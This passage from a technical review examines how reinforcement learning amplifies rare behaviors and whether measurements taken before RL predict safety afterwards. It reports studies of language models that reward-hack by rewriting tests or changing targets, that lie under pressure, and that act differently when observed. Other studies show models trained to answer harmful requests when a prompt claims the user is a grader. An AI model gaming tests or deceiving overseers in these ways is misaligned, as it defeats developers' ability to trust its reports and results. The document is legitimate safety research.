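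In other runs, the company varied the difficulty of the visible task, which was to write a short text that met conditions such as using no commas or exactly five sentences. The training reward was a weighted average of the model's score on those conditions and a hidden bonus for the word "silver".

| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
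|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible task was impossible, because every response got the same visible score and any response with "silver" beat the group average. It spread slowest when the model could steadily improve at the task, since visible scores then varied and a response with the word could still score below average. For example, suppose the visible score has a weight of 0.8 and the bonus has a weight of 0.2. A response that contains "silver" but passes half of the checks earns 0.6, while one that passes all of them without the word earns 0.8.

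Prime Intellect studied this toy hack on its own training platform, and its post offers readers free credits to run similar experiments there. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the frequencies are not base-model measurements. The post gives one onset for each condition. Repeated RL runs can differ widely in when a behavior takes off, so the gap between 47 and 51 steps may be noise, but the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

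Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a reward signal that favored words such as "goblin", which then appeared too often in the output of the company's models. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed the same overuse in its output.

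RL can also amplify behaviors that earn no reward themselves. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, apparently because the model switched to a kind of adventure story in which a weekday fits. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that RL can also amplify a more serious behavior, a model's small tendency to act differently when observed, even though the reward doesn't favor it.

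### A rare choice that became rarer

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found cases where RL made a useful rare behavior even rarer. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of puzzles, the rule has secretly changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. After one failure with the key, the chance that the rule has changed is 21 percent. After two, it is 57 percent, and the best move is to switch to the hammer.

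The researchers varied how often players in the training games switched at the right moment, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures to 1 in 23,000. They then ran GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle in time. At 1 in 23, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, RL kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and cut the model's small initial probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

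Most runs near the boundary learned to switch tools on either all nine of the tested obstacle-tool pairs or none of them. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine, 138 on none and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The run had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, and the habit carried over to that obstacle. Training can therefore spread a behavior to situations where the model never sampled it, provided that the model sampled and was rewarded for something closely related.

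Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would take off from one number, the expected count of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1-(1-q_i)^N\right).$$

Here $q_i$ is the starting model's chance of switching and winning on problem $i$, $N$ is the group size, and $r$ is how many times the run presents each problem. With about 35 such groups, the chance of taking off was 50%. With 10 it was 10%, and with 80 it was 90%.

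The formula counts groups because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same 102,400 rollouts, only one run in ten took off with groups of 256, compared with nine in ten with groups of 4 or 16. Two recipes with the same number of rollouts can therefore differ greatly in which behaviors they find. For groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the success rate from one run in ten to every run.

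The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. Lower learning rates raised it two- to threefold, while a KL penalty with β = 1 raised it by only about half. The largest model trained with RL had 85 million parameters. The team also examined Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model but could not run RL on it because it didn't play whole games reliably enough.

### Why one rare behavior grew and the other shrank

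The two experiments agree better than their main results suggest, because they measure rarity differently. Prime Intellect's frequencies are shares of all responses, and every response with the word received the bonus. In the puzzle, 1 in 232 is a share of decisions after two failures. Few games reach such a decision, and switching wins only if the rule has changed. For a run at that level with groups of four, the fitted curve predicts only about ten successful groups in 102,400 attempts. By comparison, about 20 of 12,800 rollouts would have received the bonus for "Tuesday" even if the word's rate had never risen.

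When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the predicted number. Earlier runs had failed to learn that behavior because their training budget was too small.

Competition matters as well. The forest stories probably had little to gain except the secret bonus, whereas the hammer had to compete with a key that usually works. The equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for the ratio of two outcomes also gives the growth of a single one. With $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ for its advantage,

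$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln p_i = p_i a_i - \sum_k p_k^2 a_k.$$

The first term is the behavior's own contribution. The sum comes from renormalization and is large when a common behavior also scores above average.

For example, suppose that special-casing starts at 0.1 percent of attempts and always earns 1. A good honest method makes up 60 percent and earns 0.6 on average, and a weak one makes up the other 39.9 percent and earns 0.2. The average reward is about 0.44, so special-casing has by far the largest advantage, at 0.56. But its own push is only 0.0006, while the sum is 0.019, so its probability falls at first. Once the good method has displaced the weak one, the average reward is close to what the good method earns, so that method stops gaining. Special-casing can then slowly start to grow if the run still samples it.

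This means that if a behavior doesn't take off in a short pilot run, that is weak evidence that it won't in a long one. If we expect 80 successful groups in a full run, the fitted curve gives the behavior a 90 percent chance of taking off. In a pilot a tenth as long, we would expect eight, and the chance is about 7 percent. Running many short pilots doesn't make up for this. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided one budget into eight separate restarts, the behavior took off at least once for three of ten seeds, compared with nine of ten when they spent the whole budget on one run. The numbers will differ for a large language model, but any behavior that has to build up through repeated success should show the same pattern.

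### Which behavior takes over

Several behaviors may pass both tests, and then the developer also has to know which one will dominate. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this using the format of answers to grade-school math problems. They trained models from scratch on a mixture that included three sets of worked solutions, two written as code in different styles and one in ordinary language. They then ran RL that rewarded correct answers. Each model's answers converged on one format, usually within the first pass over the problems, and the others nearly disappeared.

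The format a model settled on depended on its size. The 150-million-parameter model settled on the simpler of the two code styles. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture settled on ordinary language, even though that was its least common format before RL and the simple code was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to learn to answer correctly in words. If so, each format's reward at the start of RL was a poor predictor of the reward it could eventually reach.

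Results from two of the smaller models show more clearly the risk of relying on a base measurement. Before RL, one model gave 62 percent of its answers in the more elaborate code style and 28 percent in the simple one, and RL converged on the simple style. The other model had seen twice as much of the elaborate style in pretraining. It started with similar proportions, and its simple-style answers were more accurate, yet RL converged on the elaborate style and overall accuracy fell. Neither the frequency nor the accuracy of each style before RL would have predicted these different outcomes. In most of the experiments, however, RL converged on the format that was most accurate at the start.

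Increasing the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language answers. Chance can also affect which answer training amplifies. Lochab and colleagues built a toy model in which several correct answers started out equally likely. GRPO still concentrated on one of them, depending on which happened to appear more often in the first batches.

RL can learn to use different behaviors for different prompts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways to solve artificial arithmetic problems, working forward from the start or backward from the result. After SFT, the model chose between them at random. After RL, it used the forward method on problems that suited it and the backward method on the rest, and answered at least 95 percent correctly. Models that had learned only one method leveled off at about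 50 or 60 percent, and RL never produced a method that was missing from the SFT data.

All of this evidence concerns mathematics and answer formats. If special-casing works the same way, a model might learn to use it mainly on problems it can't solve honestly, as the tilt formula also predicts.

### A few cheating examples before RL

A base-model metric can't register methods that the model picks up during SFT. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a few bad examples can matter. In its task, a model combines given numbers to reach a target and returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The model can pass honestly or cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. Because the puzzle is simple arithmetic, the researchers always know whether the model really solved it.

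They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2 percent) had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. Filtering by test results couldn't remove these examples because the flawed test had accepted them.

Without this SFT stage, two of the eight models learned to cheat during RLVR. The researchers then took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on the collected solutions, and repeated the RL. Every model entered RL with a cheating rate near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B finished above 96 percent when always choosing the most likely next token. With ordinary random sampling, Qwen2.5-7B cheated 85 percent of the time. Two smaller models stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

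The rise is less surprising given that RL samples responses in groups. If SFT left a model cheating in 1.2 percent of its responses, the same rate as in its training examples, about 9 percent of groups of eight would contain a cheat. That is often enough for RL to reinforce cheating on puzzles where honest attempts fail, yet a test of a hundred responses would have about a 30 percent chance of finding no cheating.

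The SFT examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test in nearly every case, as its examples did. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to cheat through RL alone always changed the target number instead. A metric that measured only one of these tricks could miss the other.

Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating examples and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout RL, and the final model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles honestly. Both runs started from the same model, so any metric measured before SFT would have had the same value in each, yet the outcomes differed by more than 90 points. The starting models here were mostly instruction-tuned, but the argument applies equally to a base model.

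The starting model still mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same cheating examples as the two Qwen models but didn't adopt the cheating. A base-model metric might help predict this resistance when every candidate will be trained on the same SFT data. If the data changes after the measurement, the developer has to check the new examples for cheating with a stricter test than the one that will later supply the reward.

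## Find out whether the reward changes safety behavior at all

RL can amplify rare behaviors, but direct comparisons suggest that it often changes a model's safety behavior less than SFT does when the reward has nothing to do with safety. An earlier measurement can then stay roughly accurate, but it can become useless within about 50 training steps if the reward favors misbehavior. A developer therefore has to work out what the reward favors before deciding how far to trust the metric.

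### Rewards for mathematics and code

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code and two trained with SFT on mathematics. They sent 1,418 harmful requests to each model and to the model it started from, and used a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not. On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8 points.

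The table gives the rates, in percent, on the largest set of requests, 1,000 prompts from a collection called BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR on math, with GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR on math, with REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR on math | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 14.3 | 17.1 |
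| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on math | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

RLVR changed safety in both directions, which the average doesn't show. The two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a great deal from a very bad start, and the other four got slightly worse. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose by 5.8 points, well beyond sampling error, although its rates on the four smaller sets of requests barely changed. The claim that RLVR has no effect on safety is therefore too strong, even for this study.

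The models' ranking changed less than their rates did. The four starting models finished RLVR on mathematics in the same order they began, whichever of the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs is used. This is encouraging for a developer with a metric, but it is an easy test because the same requests were used before and after training and the starting rates are far apart.

The comparison with SFT is weaker than the averages suggest. Other groups trained the two public SFT models from the same starting point, and their rates differ by 23 points, so the choice of examples clearly matters. Learning to reason at length may also explain part of the increase. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage. With the same weights, its safety score on requests involving deception was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it.

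RL can also make a model less safe when the reward is unrelated to safety. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) studied models trained with RL to use a search tool. Like the instruction-tuned models they started from, they still refused most harmful requests. But after a minimal trigger to start searching, they made a series of harmful searches and scored worse on safety than their starting models. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this decline.

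Khursheed and colleagues saw a similar mixture after ordinary coding RL, in which the model fixed bugs and couldn't edit the tests that graded it. They had first trained two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a constitution, a document of rules and preferences. After the coding RL, both versions cheated less on one set of impossible coding tasks, but they lied more often when pressured to state something false, up from about 18 percent to 25 and 23 percent. They had also been trained to prefer American companies, and went from choosing them nearly always to choosing them 60 and 77 percent of the time. The coding reward favored none of these changes. A preference for certain cheeses, taught in the same way, mostly survived the various kinds of RL in the study, and no obvious difference between the two preferences would have let a developer predict which one would last. Each version went through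 this coding RL only once.

### A check on the model's own rollouts

The tilt formula gives a way to see whether a reward favors unsafe responses to the training prompts. Let $s$ be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. For a single prompt, the share of safe responses at the optimum differs from the starting share by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(s,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

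The covariance on the right is positive if safe responses tend to get higher rewards than unsafe ones, negative if they tend to get lower rewards, and zero if safety and reward are independent. Cho and colleagues use a version of this covariance as an upper bound on how much safety can change.

If the reward is a pass-or-fail check and β is small, a developer can sample attempts at one problem from the model about to enter RL, then compare a behavior's share of all attempts with its share of the passing ones. In the earlier example, special-casing made up 1 percent of all attempts and 4.8 percent of passing ones, so the reward favored it. If the two shares were equal, the reward would be neutral toward the behavior on this problem. This comparison requires only some sampling, but it can't detect a behavior that is too rare to appear in the sample.

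The formula treats each prompt separately. A harmful request that never appears in training earns no reward, so the formula predicts no change in how the model answers it. But in a real network, the same weights produce the answers to math problems and to harmful requests, so training on one can affect the other. This presumably explains the 32-billion-parameter model's higher rate on BeaverTails.

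Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for prompts where safety and reward aren't independent. The bound is the square root of the χ² divergence, a measure of distance, and it is too loose to help much here. If a fifth of the starting model's responses pass and training keeps only those, the bound on the change is 2, but a share can't change by more than 1.

### Why RL may disturb unrelated behavior less

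In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for why RL often does little damage to behavior outside the task. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, using no KL penalty in GRPO. For the language tasks, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, science questions or tool use. At the same performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and writing code, than the SFT models. A separate study, *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models.

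For example, in one small image-recognition task, a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a 6. RL can achieve a perfect score by making the odd answers rarer and leaving the even ones in their existing proportions. SFT has to match its labels, so if every even digit is labeled 8, the network must move nearly all its probability to 8, even though favoring 8 over the other even answers doesn't improve its score.

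In this task, Shenfeld and colleagues could predict how much a network forgot by using KL divergence to measure how far its answers on the new task had moved from the starting network's. This measure explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71 percent in the language models. They calculated it in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, but in the digit task the usual direction explained almost as much of the variation, 93 percent.

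The protection comes from training on responses close to the model's own, and RL is only one way to get them. When Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the labels that required the least change to the model, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on responses from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. Their version of RL that reinforced correct responses and ignored wrong ones behaved much like GRPO, so the protection doesn't come from penalizing failures.

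The SFT results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) point to the same cause. The SFT examples came from a Qwen model, and training on them caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, which presumably already wrote more like the examples. The Qwen model trained on these examples also scored higher than the RL models on one test of science knowledge outside the training task. A developer therefore can't assume that SFT is destructive without knowing where the examples came from.

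Other results cast doubt on the idea that distance alone determines forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), RL preserved more of the earlier abilities than SFT did, despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found two runs that had moved almost exactly as far. The SFT run retained 83 percent of its earlier performance, and the run that used a teacher's feedback on the model's own samples retained 95 percent. Both findings still favor training on the model's own responses, but they suggest that a low KL divergence does not guarantee that everything else stayed the same.

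Most of this evidence concerns capabilities, and forgetting to refuse harmful requests may not follow the same rule as forgetting how to answer science questions. Shenfeld and colleagues also leave open whether their result holds for the largest models. Their principle applies only to solutions that earn the reward. If honest attempts at a problem always fail, every passing response involves cheating, so learning the passing distribution closest to the starting model does not prevent cheating.

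### Rewards that favor misbehavior

Khursheed and colleagues tested this case in the same constitution-trained models. The constitutions contained the same rules, including one against gaming evaluations, but gave different reasons for them. In the "assigned rules" version, the model had to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. In the "value-grounded" version, most rules followed from loyalty to the United States, a value the team chose as a test case. The team then trained the models with 50 steps of RL on coding environments where cheating could earn the reward.

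On impossible coding problems, the assigned-rules model cheated 52 percent of the time after this RL, and the value-grounded model 13 percent. After ordinary coding RL, their rates were 0.5 and 6.4 percent, so the model that looked safer under the ordinary reward cheated more when the reward favored cheating. The tilt formula allows this reversal when the model with the lower starting rate has the larger reward gap, though Khursheed and colleagues didn't measure the gaps.

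The reversal is weak evidence, however. The test had 204 problems, so the rates after ordinary coding RL amount to one case of cheating for one model and 13 for the other, from a single training run of each. The rates after RL that rewarded cheating are averages over at most three runs, and Khursheed and colleagues report that the two models didn't differ by more than repeat runs of the same model did. Repeating the experiment might well reverse the order. The experiment does show that neither model's rate after ordinary coding RL indicated how much it could cheat under the other reward. The cheating rate of the original gpt-oss-20b, without a constitution, also went from 3 to 38 percent.

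In a clearer case from the same study, the starting difference almost disappeared during RL when the reward favored answering harmful requests written as math problems. Before RL, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 percent of such requests, and the constitution-trained models to at most 1.4 percent. After 60 steps, the rates were 82 percent for gpt-oss-20b and about 60 percent for the constitution-trained models. After 120 steps, they were 92 percent and between 85 and 91 percent. A developer who stopped at 60 steps would conclude that the constitution helped somewhat, but would see almost no benefit after another 60.

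The models still refused nearly all harmful requests in their ordinary wording, because the reward penalized answering those. In another run, the reward favored harmful answers only when the prompt opened with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Before RL, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. By the end, it gave them to 96 percent of requests with the paragraph and under 1 percent without it. A metric based on ordinary harmful requests would have shown almost no harmful answers before or after training. These rewards are deliberately artificial, but any reward that favors a behavior only in certain situations could produce a change that such a metric misses.

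Differences between the starting models survived better in behavior further from what the reward targeted. After RL that rewarded cheating on code, the constitution-trained models still gamed the scoring of short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by its number of grateful phrases, about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. A base-model metric may therefore predict an outcome under a flawed reward if the outcome is far enough from the flaw, but that distance is hard to judge in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that a model that learned to hack the reward on real coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

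### Rewards for good behavior

RL can also improve safety in situations the model wasn't trained on. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of the data in an OpenAI RL run with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute, on ordinary RL data. The model trained on the new conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 tests that weren't part of its training, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Its scores were statistically significantly higher on 30 tests and lower on three.

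Another model received only health conversations in the 5 percent, but it still did better on coding tasks that give a model the chance to hack the reward. It scored 40 percent for avoiding hacks, against 14 percent for the comparison model. As with the two runs in *Countdown-Code*, no metric measured before RL could have distinguished these models, because they had the same starting point. Their training differed in only 5 percent of the RL data.

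The improvement came from the reward, not the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did no better than the comparison model on any of the ten tests they checked. A developer who records a recipe's prompts but not exactly what the grader rewards would therefore miss what caused the improvement.

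Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The model refused 24 percent of requests in the alignment tests, versus 13 percent for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. The comparison model had also been through ordinary RL, so these results don't show how either model compares with the model before RL. Some of the advantage could come from avoiding damage that ordinary RL does.

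Jagadeesh and colleagues make a related point about their final experiment, which tested whether good behavior would survive later training. After SFT on bad medical advice, the scores of the model that had learned beneficial traits fell much less on general alignment tests than the comparison model's did. On one test of misalignment, for example, it lost 8 points and the other model lost 36. But this time the comparison model had not been through RL, and the team cautions that a large amount of RL might make a model harder to change, whatever the RL rewards.

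### Whether the starting model matters more under RL

If the starting model influences the outcome more under RL than under SFT, an early measurement should be more useful for RL. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this greater influence when they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as bad car-maintenance advice, makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. They compared versions of each model with and without ordinary safety training. Under SFT on bad advice, both versions of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. Under RL that rewarded bad advice, the version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the version with it.

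As an explanation, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the starting model's habits matter more in RL because RL learns from that model's own responses, while SFT replaces them with responses from another source. This fits the mathematics, since the ideal SFT model copies its examples and the tilt rescales the starting probabilities. But the SFT and RL experiments used different models, and the team compared RL checkpoints from before the models became too incoherent, so those checkpoints may not have been equally far into training. The starting models also differed in their safety training, which comes after the base model, so the result is more direct support for measuring the checkpoint that enters RL than for measuring the base model.

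Jia and colleagues found nearly the opposite when the training was meant to make models safer. SFT on one set of safety examples raised safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.39 for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 but by only 0.02 for an IBM Granite model. They report that RL improved safety more consistently across model families. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1 itself, which probably made them easier for the first model to learn from. Granite also started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve.

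The two studies can both be right. Wang and colleagues used examples written by GPT-4o to train two versions of GPT-4o, so neither had much of an advantage in learning from them. Jia and colleagues used examples that suited one model much better than the other. Under RL, a reward that every model can learn to satisfy may make different starting models behave more alike, while behavior that the reward doesn't directly control may still depend on the starting model. If so, early measurement is most useful under RL for predicting side effects. No experiment has yet tested this by putting the same set of base models through both supervised fine-tuning and RL.

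The base model may be too early a point to measure, at least for opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama and Qwen base models through post-training and asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. With SFT on conversations between people and ChatGPT, the smallest Llama model's probability of taking a neutral position on immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With SFT on a synthetic instruction dataset, it rose by 1 point. The same base model therefore acquired different opinions from datasets meant mainly to teach it to follow instructions.

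Later training on human preferences changed the answers less. The researchers used DPO, a variant of it called SimPO, and PPO. PPO is an RL method with a KL penalty, and its reward model here was trained on the preference data. Most shifts were under 15 points, though support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. The preferred and rejected responses in the standard datasets mostly took similar positions, so they provided little signal for favoring one side. When the researchers made pairs that took opposite sides, DPO changed the models' opinions considerably, but PPO still barely changed them. PPO changed them more with a weaker KL penalty (a smaller β).

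These experiments didn't include RLVR, and they measured opinions on issues such as immigration rather than a tendency to cheat on tests. But they give a developer a reason to repeat the measurement after SFT, since SFT may change the base model's stated opinions before RL begins.

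## Choose base measurements suited to reinforcement learning

Developers also have to decide what to measure, whether they test the base model or the checkpoint that enters RL. An average rate of misbehavior may predict behavior after SFT fairly well but still miss what matters for RL. The best evidence on this choice comes from work on capability, where several groups have compared how well different measurements taken before RL predict math and coding scores afterwards.

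### Predicting mathematics scores after RL

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Among models trained from Llama3-8B, scores after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in scores after RL. Eight passes over the same SFT examples gave better scores after SFT than two passes did, but worse scores after RL.

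The effect of the same recipe also depended on the starting model. As the team added SFT examples, Mistral-NeMo-12B scored higher both after SFT and after RL. Qwen3-4B scored substantially higher after SFT, but its scores after RL stayed about the same.

Kang and colleagues tested two other predictors. One is held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts reasoning examples that were not in its SFT data, and which rises when a model overfits. The other is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem in $c$ of $n$ attempts, an unbiased estimate is

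$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A problem solved in 2 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.8 percent but a pass@64 of 44 percent. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final scores.

| What varied in SFT | Starting model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
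| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | Not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | Not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't compare models trained on different SFT datasets, because it then also reflects how much each dataset differs from the held-out examples. In the second row, Pass@64 ranked the models well but explained only 57 percent of the variation in their final scores, compared with 79 percent for held-out loss. A developer could have used Pass@64 to pick the best model but not to forecast its score.

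Kang and colleagues took all these measurements after SFT, and the Llama and Mistral models were already assistants before SFT. They left Qwen3 out of the comparison because its final scores hardly varied, so the correlations come only from cases where the choice of SFT made a difference.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL directly on base-model checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after RL as well. This is limited evidence for pass@k in particular, because later checkpoints are better at most things, and any measure that improves during pretraining would probably show the same pattern. From some early checkpoints, RL worked with one random seed and failed with another, a difference that no measurement of the checkpoint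 could have predicted.

### Why pass@k should help, and where it fails

GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, so its progress depends on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40 percent of the time. The first has a higher pass@1, at 50 percent compared with 40, but the second has a pass@64 of nearly 100 percent and gives RL much more to learn from.

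If RL mainly helps a model usually solve tasks it previously solved only occasionally, its advantage over the model it started from should shrink as both get more attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found this for factual questions: RL-trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrowed as the number approached 256. But in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the RL-trained model still beat its base model at 64 attempts on two of three categories of agent tasks, though its lead was modest on one of the two.

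Adding or removing an SFT stage before RL may also change how a base measurement relates to the final model, even if the RL stage is identical. When Bansal and colleagues ran RL directly on a base checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, but when they ran SFT first, the RL stage raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32.

Starting points with nearly the same pass@k can also perform very differently during reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 1 to 5.8 passes over its examples. With more SFT, pass@64 stayed between 90 and 93 percent and pass@1 rose from 15 to 19 percent. But the best pass@10 reached during GRPO fell from 81 percent for the model with the least SFT to 48 percent for the one with the most, so choosing by pass@1 would have picked the worst starting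 point.

Aphale and Liu attribute this to a loss of variety. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by almost half as SFT continued. When attempts are less varied, all the attempts in a group are more likely to fail. If a model succeeds on 8.3 percent of attempts, half of its groups of eight contain no success, and below that rate it learns nothing from most groups. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stayed well above that rate, and its ranking didn't reverse. The Qwen result is somewhat uncertain because a final evaluation with more samples per problem showed a much smaller gap, 60 percent against 55.

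Predicting which problems a model will improve on is harder than ranking models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs from two starting models, using problems that those models rarely solved. Independent runs from the same starting model largely agreed on which problems improved, so there was a stable pattern to predict. But the measurements available before training, including the starting model's own pass rate, explained only 30 and 24 percent of the predictable variation in gains, compared with 54 and 58 percent for final accuracy, which partly reflects what the model could already do. If misbehavior works similarly, a metric could correctly identify the riskier base model without showing which prompts will cause trouble.

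### Complete solutions and component skills

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theory of why a model's average loss can mislead. They compare the model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ of good responses and define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

with the probability also averaged over prompts $x$. This is the share of good responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than they should be, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for success when a developer draws about $N$ responses and keeps the best one.

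For example, suppose one model makes every good response 20 times too unlikely. Another gives 90 percent of good responses the right probability and makes the other 10 percent a million times too unlikely. The second model has the smaller KL divergence from the good distribution, 1.4 nats against 3.0. It also has better coverage at $N = 10$, where it misses 10 percent of good responses and the first model misses all of them. But at $N = 100$ the first model misses none, while the second still misses 10 percent. The better starting point therefore depends on how many samples the developer can draw.

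The theorem covers picking the best of many samples, and Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions for RL are still unclear. Coverage also can't usually be computed, because nobody knows the true probabilities of good responses, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between candidate models instead. The tournament checks how often a rival assigns a real example at least $N$ times the probability that a candidate does.

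A model can also have every skill a problem requires and never produce a full solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but had never seen them combined. None of them solved any of the 150 problems that required two to four operations in sequence, even with 64 attempts at each.

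RL didn't improve two of these models at all, but it raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, from 0 to 48 percent. The difference is that before RL, Gemma-3-1B had already solved 6 of 2,000 RL training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and a test with 9,600 samples would find no successes 64 percent of the time. When the two models that had failed were given 100 worked examples of combined operations before RL, RL raised their success rates to 31 and 45 percent.

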